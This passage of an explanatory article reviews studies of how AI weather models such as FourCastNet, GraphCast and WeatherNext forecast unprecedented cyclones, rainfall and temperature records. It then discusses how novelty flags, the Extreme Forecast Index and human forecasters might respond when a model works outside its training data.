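| Full | None |
| No strong cyclones | All with a pressure below 988 hPa anywhere in the tropics (a quarter of the data) |
| Random | The same number, chosen at random from those without strong cyclones |
| No strong Pacific cyclones | All with a pressure below 988 hPa in the tropical Western Pacific |
| No strong Atlantic cyclones | All with a pressure below 988 hPa in the tropical North Atlantic |

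In ERA5, a pressure of 988 hPa roughly separates major cyclones (Categories 3 to 5 on the usual five-step scale) from weaker ones. Sun and colleagues trained 25 networks, five on each training set, from different random starts. Each network took about a week to train on four graphics processors.

Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) tested the networks on 20 cyclones from 2018 to 2023 whose pressure in ERA5 stayed below 970 hPa for at least 12 hours, which roughly corresponds to Category 5. (One of the 20 never happened. The physics-based model behind ERA5 generated it by mistake, according to the paper's *Supporting Information*.) Each network forecast each storm from 51 slightly different starting states, which gave 5,100 forecasts per training set for each stage of the storms' development.

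The networks with full or randomly thinned training data predicted the storms' development fairly well but made the storms somewhat too weak. The networks trained without strong cyclones had some skill for a day if the forecast began before the storm reached 988 hPa. After that, the predicted intensification slowed sharply, and the typical forecast barely went below 980 hPa, at least 10 hPa above the minimum pressure of every test storm. If the forecast began after the storm had passed 988 hPa, these networks predicted that it would weaken.

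Hurricane Lee's winds increased by 140 km/h in 24 hours in September 2023. Almost all forecasts from the networks trained on the full or randomly thinned data showed Lee's pressure falling below 970 hPa. Every forecast from the networks trained without strong cyclones showed Lee weakening at first and its pressure staying above 980 hPa for five days. Across the 20 storms, a few forecasts from these networks did reach 970 hPa, but only because the simulation had become unstable and was about to fail.

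The randomly thinned set rules out training-set size as the cause. All the networks also had the same design and training method, so a general tendency to flatten peaks can't explain the difference between them. The usual tests would not have revealed the problem, because the networks trained without strong cyclones were as good as the others at predicting global weather, weaker cyclones and the paths of the 20 test storms.

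Removing strong cyclones from only one ocean harmed the forecasts much less. The networks trained without strong Pacific cyclones predicted that all the Pacific test storms would intensify, many of them to well below 970 hPa. For 3 of the 13 Pacific storms, they did about as well as the networks trained on the full data. The networks trained without strong Atlantic cyclones also transferred some skill to Atlantic storms, but the test included only four.

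The training set without strong tropical cyclones still contained many midlatitude storms below 988 hPa, but these did not help the networks forecast strong tropical cyclones. A tropical cyclone gets its energy from condensing water vapor and has its strongest winds close to the center, whereas a midlatitude storm gets its energy from the contrast between warm and cold air and often combines low pressure with light winds.

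This makes it harder to choose what a detector should measure. A check against the global range of pressures would accept Hurricane Lee, even though the network trained without strong tropical cyclones would forecast it badly. Checking each ocean's range separately would flag a strong Pacific cyclone even for a network that had learned from similar storms in the Atlantic.

Sun and colleagues also tested whether the failure came from a poor grasp of physics. In a real cyclone, well above the ground, the pressure gradient balances two other forces:

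$$g\,\frac{\partial Z}{\partial r} = \frac{V^2}{r} + fV,$$

where *Z* is the height of a pressure surface, *r* the distance from the center, *V* the speed of the circling wind, *g* gravity and *f* the effect of the Earth's rotation. Neither the networks with full training data nor those without strong cyclones satisfied this equation within about 200 kilometers of the center. The successful networks were no more consistent than the failed ones, so enforcing the balance might not help with unprecedented storms.

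The experiment covers one model and one type of event. Sun and colleagues expect other AI models to have the same weakness because they learn in similar ways, but they call this speculation. They also left a wide gap between the training and test storms. The strongest tropical storm in training was at 988 hPa, and the test storms were all below 970. The networks' forecasts did go several hPa below the 988 hPa limit, and the experiment does not show how the networks would handle a storm only slightly stronger than any in training.

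### Rain in Dubai and storms elsewhere

On 16 April 2024, Dubai Airport recorded 144 mm of rain, about a year and a half's worth, according to Magnusson, Hewson and Chevallier, in *Unprecedented rainfall in the United Arab Emirates*. Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Beyond Training Data via Extrapolation versus Translocation*, studied how two AI models, GraphCast and FuXi, forecast the event. They compared the heaviest 12-hour rainfall, averaged over a square 100 kilometers wide:

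| Source | Peak rainfall near Dubai |
|---|---|
| Highest value in the training data | 33 mm |
| ERA5 for the 2024 storm | 60 mm |
| GraphCast, 5 days ahead | 55 mm |
| GraphCast, 8 days ahead | 41 mm |
| FuXi, 1 day ahead | 44 mm |
| FuXi, 5 days ahead | about 25 mm |

ECMWF's physics-based model also forecast the storm fairly accurately. Surprisingly, GraphCast predicted far more rain than its training data contained for the Dubai area. It could have extrapolated from weaker storms there or learned from equally strong storms elsewhere. Sun and colleagues call the second possibility translocation.

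"Predicting Beyond Training Data via Extrapolation versus Translocation: AI Weather Models and Dubai's Unprecedented Rainfall" favors translocation, in which a model applies what it learned from similar storms in other regions. Between 20°N and 50°N, the training data include many storms of the same type with at least as much rain as the Dubai storm, up to 126 mm in 12 hours. The paper also calculates how much GraphCast's rainfall forecast for Dubai changes when each part of the input map changes slightly. Conditions from the eastern Atlantic to the eastern Pacific had some influence on the forecast for just six hours ahead.

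The second finding is weaker support than the first because it reveals little about which training examples shaped the model, only which parts of the current weather map affect the forecast for Dubai. GraphCast applies the same learned weights at every location, which is a more direct reason to expect transfer. A firm test would be to retrain GraphCast without the similar storms elsewhere. Sun and colleagues considered this too expensive, so translocation remains an inference in this case.

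GraphCast forecast the Dubai storm well, although the storm's combination of wind and humidity was new for the area. The northward wind and the humidity about 1.5 kilometers above the city were both high, but each was within its local historical range. Together they carried more moisture north than at any time in the training data for the area. A bounding box on those two variables would have accepted the storm, but a detector that considers them jointly could have flagged it.

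GraphCast did much worse on storms that were rare but not new. Sun and colleagues examined the five heaviest rainfalls of this type between 2020 and 2023, which brought about 90 to 100 mm in 12 hours. GraphCast's five-day forecasts peaked at only 30 to 60 mm, even though its training data included heavier storms. One reason is that neural networks learn large patterns more easily than small ones. Another is that a downpour forecast slightly in the wrong place counts as two errors, one where the rain was forecast and one where it fell, so training favors smoother maps. FuXi's results for Dubai fit this explanation, because if its forecasts were capped at the training maximum, the cap would have applied to its one-day forecast too.

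The November 2026 review *Comparing Data-Driven and Numerical Weather Prediction Forecasts of Extreme Weather* cites work in which AIFS, ECMWF's AI model, also forecast the Dubai rain up to eight days ahead. According to the review, a model may successfully apply what it learned from similar events in other regions, and an event that sets a local record is not necessarily unprecedented in a global model's training data.

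A rainfall generator called StormGen has gone further beyond its training data. Its developers withheld from training the 96 storm periods with the most extreme combinations of duration and peak intensity, including Hurricane Harvey (*Generated storm lifecycles fill the rare-event tail of short rainfall records*, 2026). StormGen then produced 32 versions of each withheld storm from its initial rainfall, and many were more extreme than the training limit. But StormGen was also given a label that placed the storm in an extreme category, whereas FourCastNet had the harder task of predicting from the weather alone that a storm would become extreme.

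### The records of 2020

Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (preprint 2025, journal 2026) tested a much larger set of events in *Numerical models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*. They compared GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi, which each produce a single forecast, with HRES, the single high-resolution run of ECMWF's physics-based model.

A record here is a temperature or wind value at a land grid point that goes beyond every ERA5 value for that place and calendar month from 1979 to 2017. The year 2020 had 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records. These records are far from independent, since one heatwave can break the record at thousands of grid points and at several times. Forecasts for 2018 gave similar results.

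On ordinary weather, all three AI models predicted wind better than HRES at nearly all lead times, and GraphCast and FuXi also predicted temperature better at most lead times. On record-breaking events, HRES had smaller errors at almost every lead time, and its advantage was largest in the first few days. The AI models also predicted too few records. Their errors grew almost linearly with the margin by which an event broke the old record, while HRES's temperature errors hardly changed. Zhang and colleagues concluded that the AI models behave as if their predictions had a soft cap near the highest local value in their training data.

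### What a model trained on squared error predicts

Wessel and colleagues object that this comparison is unfair, because the AI models and HRES predict different things. Suppose tomorrow's high will be either 38°C or 42°C, with equal probability, and the local record is 41°C. The forecast *c* with the smallest expected squared error is the average:

$$\arg\min_c \; \mathbb{E}\big[(Y-c)^2\big] = \mathbb{E}[Y] = 40\,°\text{C}.$$

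If highs of 38°C and 42°C are equally likely and the existing record is between 40°C and 42°C, a model trained on squared error will predict the average, 40°C. It will never predict a record in this situation, although one occurs half the time. A single physics-based run follows one possible course of the weather, so it predicts 38°C on some occasions and 42°C on others.

Van Velthoven and colleagues add that the growth of the error with the margin is no proof of a cap. Anyone who looks only at days that turned out to be extreme selects days on which chance pushed the temperature up, and no forecast can anticipate chance. A simple model shows how large the effect is. Let a day's departure from its normal temperature be *Y* = *M* + *E*, where *M* is predictable and *E* is not, and let the two be independent bell curves centered on zero. The ideal average forecast is *M*. On days when the departure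 turned out to be *y*, that forecast averages

$$\mathbb{E}[M \mid Y = y] = \rho y, \qquad \rho = \frac{\text{Var}(M)}{\text{Var}(M) + \text{Var}(E)}.$$

An ideal forecast falls short of an observed anomaly *y* by an average of (1 − ρ)*y*, where ρ is the share of variance that is predictable. If ρ is 90%, the forecast is on average 1.2°C too low on days 12°C above normal and 1.6°C too low on days 16°C above normal. This shortfall is unrelated to the training data. Selecting events by their observed severity also affects GraphCast's results on five heavy rainfalls, which Sun and colleagues chose because they were the heaviest.

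Selection doesn't necessarily explain all of the growth Zhang and colleagues measured. In a good two-day forecast, most of the variance is predictable, so the slope should be small.

Under the simple model, the argument about unfairness is also incomplete. A perfect single run would be *M* plus a new random error unrelated to what actually happened. On the selected days, the run is therefore too low by the same average amount as the ideal average forecast, and it is less accurate. If the departures have a standard deviation of 4°C, the typical error on days 12°C above normal is 2.1°C for the single run and 1.7°C for the average forecast. But the single run predicts departures above 12°C as often as they occur, while the average forecast predicts them only 58% as often. So the difference between an average and a single run can explain why the AI models predicted too few records, but not why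 HRES had smaller errors on the records that occurred.

Something else must have favored HRES. Wessel and colleagues found that HRES's forecasts were warmer than the average of ECMWF's ensemble in more than 80% of cases of record-breaking heat in 2022, whereas the simple model would put that share at half. HRES had a finer grid than the ensemble, and researchers usually verify it against ECMWF's operational analyses, the estimates of the atmosphere that HRES starts from.

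The choice of reference data can change which model appears most accurate. When Van Velthoven and colleagues repeated the 2020 comparison for two-day forecasts on a coarser grid, all three AI models had smaller errors than HRES on heat and cold records when measured against ERA5, but larger errors when measured against the operational analyses. For the strength of record winds, HRES was better with either reference.

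Zhang and colleagues had checked for some of these problems. HRES also outperformed versions of GraphCast and Pangu-Weather adapted to the operational data when all were scored against the operational analyses. It did better again when they selected cases in which the forecast, rather than the outcome, exceeded the old record. This avoids the selection effect, but each model is then judged on different cases.

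The study is good evidence that these AI models' single forecasts underestimated records, which matters to anyone who uses those forecasts as they are. It is weaker evidence that the models cannot extrapolate, though that evidence is stronger for wind than for temperature.

### Ensembles and the heat of 2022

Comparing ensembles avoids the mismatch between averages and single runs, because every system predicts a range of outcomes. Wessel and colleagues compared ECMWF's physics-based ensemble with two AI ensembles, WeatherNext 2 and an operational version of GenCast, on land temperatures in 2022. They also tested the ECMWF ensemble with a standard statistical correction to its average and spread, fitted to forecasts from 2018 and 2019. They again counted any value outside the 1979–2017 range in ERA5 as a record, and they used the operational analyses as the truth.

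| Ensemble | Records above every member | Improvement in record probabilities | Records observed per record forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECMWF | 39–45% | – | 1.48 |
| ECMWF, corrected | 9–16% | 14% | 0.72 |
| GenCast | 11–21% | 21% | 0.94–0.96 |
| WeatherNext 2 | 9–17% | 24% | 0.97 |

The first column of numbers covers lead times from 12 hours to five days, and the other two cover a lead time of three days. The improvement is the reduction in the Brier score relative to the uncorrected ECMWF ensemble. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if a record occurred, 0 if not).

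The last column tests forecast calibration in the tail. It divides the number of records that occurred by the number expected, which is the sum of the forecast probabilities, so 1 is ideal. For every 100 records expected from the ECMWF probabilities, 148 occurred, compared with 97 for WeatherNext 2. A ratio near 1 doesn't guarantee good calibration, because probabilities that are too high in one place can cancel ones that are too low in another. Wessel and colleagues therefore also checked how far temperatures went past the threshold, given that they passed it, and the AI ensembles predicted this distribution well.

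The corrected ECMWF ensemble missed as few records as the AI ensembles did. This suggests that the uncorrected version had a high miss rate largely because its forecasts were too cool and too narrowly spread, which a simple formula could correct, rather than because its physics fails in record-breaking conditions. However, the corrected ensemble predicted more records than occurred.

Ensemble size has little to do with these results, because the ECMWF ensemble had 50 members and the AI ensembles had 56 and 64. It matters much more in *Surface temperature extremes produced by huge machine learning hindcasts of summer 2023* (Risser, Mahesh and colleagues, 2026), where an AI ensemble of 7,424 members missed 0.6% of that summer's heat extremes and the 50-member ECMWF ensemble missed 5.8%. If the outcome is interchangeable with the *M* members of an ensemble, the probability that it exceeds all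 of them is 1/(*M* + 1). That is 2% for 50 members and 0.013% for 7,424, so the larger ensemble should miss far fewer extremes even if its individual forecasts are no better. An ensemble this large is practical because AI forecasts take so little computing time.

The forecasts do worse when checked against weather stations than against the analyses. Across 5,778 stations, each with its own historical record, the two AI ensembles missed 50% to 52% of heat records, meaning that the observed temperature was higher than every forecast in the ensemble. The ECMWF ensemble still did worse, missing 62% to 63%. Some of these misses are probably unavoidable, because a thermometer can measure local heat that disappears in the average over a grid cell some 25 kilometers wide.

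With ERA5 as the truth, the ranking depended on the score used and the time of day, and the ECMWF ensemble was better at assigning probabilities to records at midnight UTC. The two references differ on which cases are records. ERA5 had 622,799 record-breaking cases in 2022 and the operational analyses had 795,818, but only 317,268 were in both, partly because the operational analyses represent mountains in more detail. An older version of GenCast, trained only on ERA5, showed the opposite pattern in 2020. It beat the ECMWF ensemble against ERA5 and did worst against the operational analyses.

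Some of the 2022 records were also not new to the AI models. Van Velthoven and colleagues report that the version of WeatherNext 2 behind the public 2022 forecasts was trained on data through 2021, while Wessel and colleagues measured records against a 1979–2017 baseline. A temperature that broke the baseline record in 2022 could have already occurred at the same place in 2019 and been part of the training data.

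Van Velthoven and colleagues used records from 1979 to 2021, which closes this gap. They scored each forecast only on the range beyond a threshold *u*:

$$\int_u^\infty \big[F(z) - \mathbf{1}\{x \le z\}\big]^2 \, dz,$$

where *F*(*z*) is the forecast probability of a temperature of at most *z*, and *x* is the actual temperature. Lower is better. The score includes days without a record, so a model can't do well by predicting extremes all the time. They first set *u* at the old record and then raised it in steps, measured in standard deviations of the local monthly maximum.

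For two-day heat forecasts scored against ERA5, the AI models' advantage grew as *u* rose. The four AI ensembles beat the ECMWF ensemble by 18% to 34% at the record and by 55% to 62% at two standard deviations beyond it. If the AI models had a cap near the training maximum, their advantage should have shrunk.

Most of that gain came from days without such extreme heat. At the higher threshold, the ECMWF ensemble predicted 8.3 times as many cases as occurred. Only 28 occurred, counting each grid point and time separately, and WeatherNext 2's overall temperature forecasts for them were 18% worse than ECMWF's. The results for cold are better evidence of skill on real extremes. On the 203 cases two standard deviations beyond the record, WeatherNext 2's error in this score was about half of ECMWF's. Results for wind were mixed. One AI ensemble, ArchesWeatherGen, was better than ECMWF's at all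 thresholds and lead times, while GenCast-mini was worse at all of them.

These results don't contradict FourCastNet's failure. They cover a single year and show how accurate AI forecasts were relative to ECMWF's, not how accurate they were in absolute terms. They also test local records, and Van Velthoven and colleagues note that a new local record may resemble conditions that a global model has learned from elsewhere. For example, London first reached 40°C in 2022, but much of the world had already been that hot. Wessel and colleagues say that their results don't rule out limits to extrapolation. Retraining an AI ensemble without the strongest heatwaves from anywhere in the world would test this more directly.

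### Recent cyclone seasons

Newer AI models predict the paths of tropical cyclones very well, but many still underestimate the storms' strength. Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, tested three AI ensembles on 178 cyclones. For about 90% of the 41 storms from 2025 that they could compare, FGN, the design behind WeatherNext 2, gave the storm's actual positions a higher probability than the ECMWF ensemble did. The operational GenCast did so for 78%.

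Both AI ensembles underestimated the strongest winds in the first several days of the forecast, while ECMWF's average error stayed below 10%. The training data may be partly responsible, because ERA5 underestimates cyclone winds and the AI forecasts' wind speeds stayed close to ERA5's even after further training on the operational analyses. A model can therefore underestimate a strong storm even if it was trained on many of them, because the training data understated their winds.

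Google DeepMind's WeatherNext Cyclones adds observed tracks and wind speeds from nearly 5,000 historical storms to its training data. *WeatherNext* (2026) reports that on storms from 2023 and 2024, the model's three-day forecasts of track, strength and wind structure were on average as good as earlier models' two-day forecasts. In 2025 the model helped the US National Hurricane Center predict that Hurricane Melissa would intensify rapidly and strike Jamaica. Google DeepMind increased the ensemble from 50 members to 1,000 for the 2026 season, partly to capture rare events of this kind.

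The one-day gain is an average over all the 2023 and 2024 storms, and most storms resemble earlier ones. The model was also trained on a record of nearly 5,000 storms, including many of Category 5. The FourCastNet networks that failed had no Category 5 storms in their training data.

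## What a novelty flag should tell a forecaster

Forecasters judge a model mainly by its average error over many past forecasts, which is a poor guide to its error in rare weather. From 2018 to 2022, the US National Hurricane Center's two-day forecasts of wind speed in eastern Pacific storms were off by 24 km/h on average. For Hurricane Otis in October 2023, the average error over six forecasts was 96 km/h, according to the center's report on the storm, *Hurricane Otis* (Reinhart and Reinhart, 2024). Adding six forecasts that bad to 244 ordinary ones would raise the average by less than 2 km/h.

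Otis struck Acapulco as a Category 5 hurricane, killing at least 52 people, destroying more than 51,000 homes and causing $12 billion to $16 billion in damage. In Axios' *How Hurricane Otis shocked forecasters in a "nightmare scenario"* (2023), National Hurricane Center director Mike Brennan explained that forecasters had expected a hurricane, but a Category 4 or 5 hurricane has very different impacts. A flag warning them that the usual error figures didn't apply would have been valuable. Whether a detector could have provided that warning depends partly on where in the forecast it runs.

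### Three places for a detector

Most AI weather models use each output as the next input, so a detector can score the starting state, the intermediate states or the predicted outcome.

Scoring the starting state gives the earliest warning, but that state may contain little that is unusual, as Otis shows. Two days before landfall, Otis was a tropical storm with winds of about 65 km/h. A day later its winds had reached 100 km/h, and over the next 21 hours they rose to 270 km/h. Only one storm in the eastern Pacific record, Patricia in 2015, had strengthened faster. Weak tropical storms are common in the training data of AI models, so an input detector would probably have raised no flag two days ahead, although nobody seems to have tested this. The sea near the coast was 1–2°C warmer than normal for October. A detector that included sea temperature might have registered this, but a patch of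 warm water changes very little of a global weather map.

The detector also scores an estimate of the atmosphere, which can look more ordinary than the actual atmosphere. About 13 hours before Hurricane Otis made landfall, data from a US Air Force Reserve reconnaissance aircraft indicated that the storm probably had winds of 185 km/h, while satellite-based estimates for the same time ranged from about 110 to 165 km/h.

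Intermediate states have a different problem, because a model's output differs from real weather data from the first step. Cai and Lin (2026), in *Nipping the Butterfly Effect in the Bud*, trained a simple classifier to separate ERA5 reanalysis states from one-step forecasts by the AI model AuroraTW. The forecasts looked realistic even to experts, but the classifier was right almost 100% of the time. Unlike that classifier, a novelty detector would not have examples of both kinds to learn from, but a sensitive one that used reanalysis as its reference could still flag every forecast.

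The gap between forecast states and real ones grew with lead time, and so did the errors. The average temperature error rose from 0.6°C at six hours to 2.6°C at seven days. Cai and Lin attribute this to the same feedback between errors and unfamiliar inputs that can destabilize a corrected climate model. They approximate the error *e*ₖ after *k* steps as

$$e_k \approx (J_g + J_\varepsilon)\, e_{k-1} + \varepsilon_k,$$

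where ε*ₖ* is the new error made in that step, *J*ε describes how the model's one-step error changes with its input, and *J*g describes how the atmosphere itself amplifies small differences. Only *J*ε involves the feedback they describe. Even a perfect model, with ε*ₖ* and *J*ε both zero, would amplify errors in the starting state through *J*g. A seven-day forecast can therefore go badly wrong without ever passing through an unfamiliar state. And since drift and error both grow with lead time, their correlation doesn't show that the strangest of several seven-day forecasts is the worst one.

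It is fairer to compare an intermediate state with other forecasts by the same model at the same lead time than with reanalysis. Reanalysis doesn't fully describe the training data for many models. GraphCast, FuXi and others also train on their own multi-step output, according to *Regularization of ML models for Earth systems by using longer model timesteps* (2025).

Intermediate states that resemble the training data don't prove that a forecast is good either. In *Long-Rollout Stability in AI Weather Models* (2026), two AI models started from random noise and gradually turned it into realistic weather that followed the seasons. A detector that checked only the later states could fail to flag a forecast that had no connection to the actual atmosphere.

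A detector at the last of the three places, the predicted outcome, can flag only extremes that the model predicts. *Kunyu* (2023) compared AI forecasts of Otis, and even the strongest forecast reached only tropical-storm winds. Such weak forecasts were typical of the time. In *Evaluation of Tropical Cyclone Track and Intensity Forecasts*, DeMaria and DeMaria (2024) found that four AI models almost always weakened the storms of the 2023 season, especially in the first 24 hours. So a detector at any of the three places would probably have missed Otis.

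Hurricane Melissa too was only a tropical storm five days before it hit Jamaica in October 2025, and it later tied the Atlantic record for wind speed, according to The Eyewall's *2025 Atlantic Hurricane Season in review*. But this time the hurricane center predicted five days ahead that the storm would strengthen rapidly to Category 4, according to a NOAA presentation. A novelty detector applied to the starting state would probably have treated the two storms alike, while one applied to the outcome would have flagged Melissa and not Otis, even though forecasters got Melissa largely right.

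### Validating the flag

Novelty and error can combine in four ways. The examples in the top row assume that an ordinary tropical storm counts as familiar:

| | Small error | Large error |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar input | Melissa, five days before landfall | Otis, two days before landfall |
| Novel input | A climate-model network that coped with seas 4°C warmer than in training | FourCastNet trained without strong cyclones, then started from one |

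A perfect novelty detector flags every input outside the training data and nothing else. Its flags are useful as warnings only if large forecast errors are more common on those inputs than on others. This can differ between models and between kinds of weather, so a forecast service has to measure it.

The service could start with an archive of forecasts for years that the model did not train on. It would define a large error in advance, such as the worst tenth for that lead time, season and region, then score each starting state and compare

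$$\Pr(\text{large error} \mid \text{flag}) \quad \text{with} \quad \Pr(\text{large error} \mid \text{no flag}).$$

Suppose an archive holds 2,000 forecasts, of which 200 have large errors, and the detector flags 100. If 11 of the flagged forecasts have large errors, the rate is 11%, against 9.9% for the rest. The flag is then almost no help in predicting large errors, even if the detector identifies novel inputs perfectly. If 40 of the 100 have large errors, the rates are 40% and 8.4%, and the flag is a serious warning, although 160 of the 200 large errors still occur in unflagged forecasts.

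Grouping forecasts by flag also avoids the selection effect that Van Velthoven and colleagues described, because a flag on the starting state comes before the outcome.

The comparison may rest on very little evidence, because a hundred flagged forecasts may come from only ten weather episodes. The flag should also add information to the ensemble spread, which forecasters already have. If flagged and unflagged forecasts with the same spread are equally accurate, the flag is redundant. Raonić and colleagues compared their certificate with the errors of 12-hour humidity forecasts, but there appears to be no published test of this kind for a full global AI weather model. Until someone runs one, a forecaster can learn little from a flag beyond how the input compares with the training data.

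### The Extreme Forecast Index

ECMWF already publishes a measure of how unusual a predicted outcome is. Its Extreme Forecast Index (EFI) compares an ensemble forecast with the model climate, a set of forecasts for past years at the same place, time of year and lead time. ECMWF's user guide, *Extreme forecast index*, explains that probabilities alone are not enough, because a 30% chance of more than 20 mm of rain in six hours is ordinary in New Delhi in July but would be extreme in Cairo.

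The formula, as *Seamless prediction of high-impact weather events* (2023) gives it, is

$$\text{EFI} = \frac{2}{\pi} \int_0^1 w(p)\,\big[p - F(p)\big]\, dp, \qquad w(p) = \frac{1}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}},$$

where *F*(*p*) is the share of ensemble members below the *p* quantile of the model climate. If the forecast looks just like the climate, *F*(*p*) = *p* and the index is 0. It reaches 1 when every member is at or above the highest value in the climate, and −1 when every member is at or below the lowest.

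The integral has a simple solution. A member at quantile *q* of the model climate contributes

$$\frac{4}{\pi}\arcsin\sqrt{q} - 1,$$

and the EFI is the average contribution. A member at the median contributes 0, one at the 90th percentile 0.59, one at the 99th percentile 0.87 and one at the record 1. If 60% of the members are at the record and 40% at the median, the index is therefore 0.6. Zsótér (2006), in *Recent developments in extreme weather forecasting*, gives the same example and reports that an earlier version of the index, without the weight *w*(*p*), came to only 0.19. ECMWF had added this weight to make the index more sensitive to the tails.

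ECMWF's guide says EFI values from 0.5 to 0.8 signify unusual weather and values above 0.8 very unusual weather. When all ensemble members agree, the formula above gives 0.8 at about the 98th percentile of the model climate. Weather that extreme occurs on roughly one day in 40 for the time of year, so a high EFI does not mean the weather is unprecedented.

Members far beyond the climate record still contribute only 1, so the index can't separate a narrow record from an enormous one. A second index, the Shift of Tails, does this by comparing the forecast's 90th percentile, *F*₉₀, with the 90th and 99th percentiles of the model climate, *C*₉₀ and *C*₉₉:

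$$\text{SOT} = \frac{F_{90} - C_{99}}{C_{99} - C_{90}}.$$

With climate percentiles of 34°C and 38°C, a forecast whose 90th percentile is 42°C scores 1, and one at 46°C scores 2.

The EFI resembles a novelty score, but it compares the model's output with the model's own forecasts, whereas an input detector compares the input with the training data. Using the model's own forecasts as the reference cancels constant biases, because a model that always runs 2°C too cool also has a climate that is 2°C too cool. The two measures can disagree. An ordinary tropical storm can lead to a high EFI, and a faulty observation can make the starting state look strange without leading to an unusual forecast.

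A high EFI is no reason to distrust a forecast. *Huge Ensembles Part I* (2024) states that the index shows how unusual a forecast is and doesn't measure its accuracy. Forecasts of extremes do fail. Magnusson (2026), in a presentation for ECMWF, lists a cold spell forecast for late January 2026 as a false alarm. For Otis, the index might well have been high near Acapulco, because even a tropical storm is unusual at any one place. But it could not have revealed a Category 5 hurricane that none of the ensemble members contained.

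The EFI also works for AI ensembles. Risser and colleagues report that the index from their AI model matched the one from ECMWF's physics-based ensemble. According to slides posted on the Japanese site yoho.jp (2026), the published EFI comes from the physics-based system, and ECMWF did not appear to publish one for its AI model, AIFS.

### What to do after a flag

Consulting a physics-based ensemble is quick and usually free, since most weather services already have one. But replacing the AI forecast with it makes sense only if the physics-based system does better on flagged cases. The AI ensembles generally did better for record heat and cold in 2022, so an automatic switch to the physics-based forecast, like the gate in a climate model, could have made those forecasts worse.

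Physics-based models can also make large errors. The American global model's two-day forecasts of Otis's winds were off by an average of 116 km/h, and the European model's by 105 km/h. A simple statistical formula based on past storms and Otis's recent behavior was off by 56 km/h, although six forecasts of one storm are too few to rank the methods. Some of the models predicted that Otis would dissipate because they forecast stronger wind shear (a change of wind with height that can tear a storm apart) than the storm met.

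In the National Weather Service's *A Q&A with NHC Science Operation Officer Wallace Hogsett*, Hogsett says that AI and physics-based models make different kinds of errors, which helps forecasters understand the range of possible outcomes. If the two kinds of model disagree after a flag, that would be a good reason for caution. Their agreement gives only limited reassurance, because in 2023 both kinds forecast Hurricane Otis to be far weaker than it was.

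Widening the stated uncertainty is justified when past errors in flagged cases were larger than the ensemble's spread implied, and the size of those errors shows how much to widen it. Suppose the ensemble predicts 37°C with a standard deviation of 1.5°C, but errors after similar flags had a standard deviation of 2.4°C. Assuming normal distributions, using the larger figure raises the chance of passing 40°C from 2.3% to 10.6%, which might be enough to trigger a heat warning. If the flag is unrelated to error, the same adjustment makes a well-calibrated forecast overstate its uncertainty. Risser and colleagues found that their ensemble's spread was already about as large as its typical error, especially at ten days.

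Widening a forecast's uncertainty helps little when its central estimate is far off. If a forecast for Otis had predicted winds of 110 km/h with a standard deviation of 30 km/h, doubling the standard deviation would have raised the chance of winds of at least 270 km/h to only about 0.4%.

Referring a flagged case to a person works best if that person can get information the model didn't have. There is some evidence that experts add value in such cases. In the 2025 season, official forecasts predicted rapid intensification better than the models did, according to Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues (2026), in *Forecast Verification Report*. With Otis, aircraft data showed forecasters that every model had the storm wrong, but by then it was strengthening fast and was less than 12 hours from landfall. A flag two days earlier might have justified an earlier flight. But people can look into only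 a few cases a day, and most flags are false alarms when novelties are rare, so referral needs a strict cutoff.

The fourth response, simulating more cases and adding them to the training data, can't help with today's forecast. It suits a type of weather that the detector keeps flagging and the model keeps getting wrong. The FourCastNet experiment suggests that missing examples can cause such failures. The simulated cases have to be realistic, though, and the physics-based models that failed to predict Otis might not simulate similar storms realistically. To address errors caused by drift, Cai and Lin trained AuroraTW further on its own one-step forecasts, which take less computation to produce than simulated cases. This reduced its errors at long lead times.

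When a model is wrong in the same direction nearly every time, correcting its forecasts is better than flagging them. AIFS, for example, dramatically underestimated the intensity of cyclones. In *AIFS-TC*, Allen, Bruinsma and colleagues (2026) added a simple correction, and the corrected forecasts were competitive with the best operational ones from 12 hours to seven days ahead, including for rapid intensification.

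### What makes forecasters trust AI guidance

A flag also has to fit the way forecasters decide what to believe. In *Exploring NWS Forecasters' Assessment of AI Guidance Trustworthiness*, Cains, Wirz and colleagues (2024) interviewed 16 US National Weather Service forecasters, each about one of two experimental AI products that predicted either severe hail or thunderstorm type. The forecasters thought aloud as they read about how the product worked, what data it was trained on and how well it had performed, and sorted each piece of information by whether it raised or lowered their trust. Cains and colleagues concluded that trust in a new tool develops over time and isn't automatic.

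Wirz, Demuth and colleagues (2024), in *National Weather Service (NWS) Forecasters' Perceptions of AI/ML*, combined those interviews with 13 others about coastal fog. They told 17 of the 29 forecasters at the start that the product used AI, and the other 12 only at the end. The AI label did not hurt the product's reputation and made some forecasters more enthusiastic. Some cared little about how developers had built a product and more about how accurate its forecasts were.

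The forecasters also worried that AI would miss rare events for lack of training cases and that people would rely on it outside the conditions it was trained for, according to McGovern's summary of this research in *Understanding and Evaluating Trust in AI Forecasts*. In principle, a novelty flag addresses the second concern. None of these studies tested one, but they suggest that a flag alone would not persuade many forecasters. A flag that came with similar past cases and the model's errors in them would be closer to what they look for.

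Forecasters' impressions can't replace that record. McGovern describes a 2024 trial in which participants compared seven-day forecasts from three AI models with those from the American physics-based model, the GFS. They rated the GFS best on 11 of 20 days and GraphCast, the highest-rated AI model, best on 4. But they rated the GFS best more often than it had the best objective score, probably because its maps had more realistic detail.

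### Current practice

No weather service appears to issue novelty flags with its AI forecasts, although one could be using them internally. The hurricane center first used AI models in real-time operations in 2025. Hogsett describes testing them beforehand, reading them alongside other models and keeping experts in charge, but does not mention an automatic check for unfamiliar inputs. The closest published product is ECMWF's EFI, which measures how unusual the forecast weather is, not whether the model is working outside its training data.

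Interest in such checks may grow now that AI models run as public services. In *Machine learning is revolutionizing weather forecasting*, Dueben, Bauer and colleagues (2026) argue that weather centers will have to adapt how they assure quality and maintain trust. In *Explainability and Adversarial Vulnerability in AI-Based Weather Forecasting Systems*, a white paper for the European Union's Destination Earth program, Mahendran, Schmidt and Benn-Maksimovic (2026) recommend continuous monitoring for anomalies, mainly to catch deliberate tampering with the data. They also recommend voluntary codes of conduct that include human oversight. Individual countries are responsible for issuing weather warnings, so the EU's AI Act doesn't specifically regulate weather forecasting, and the codes would therefore be voluntary.
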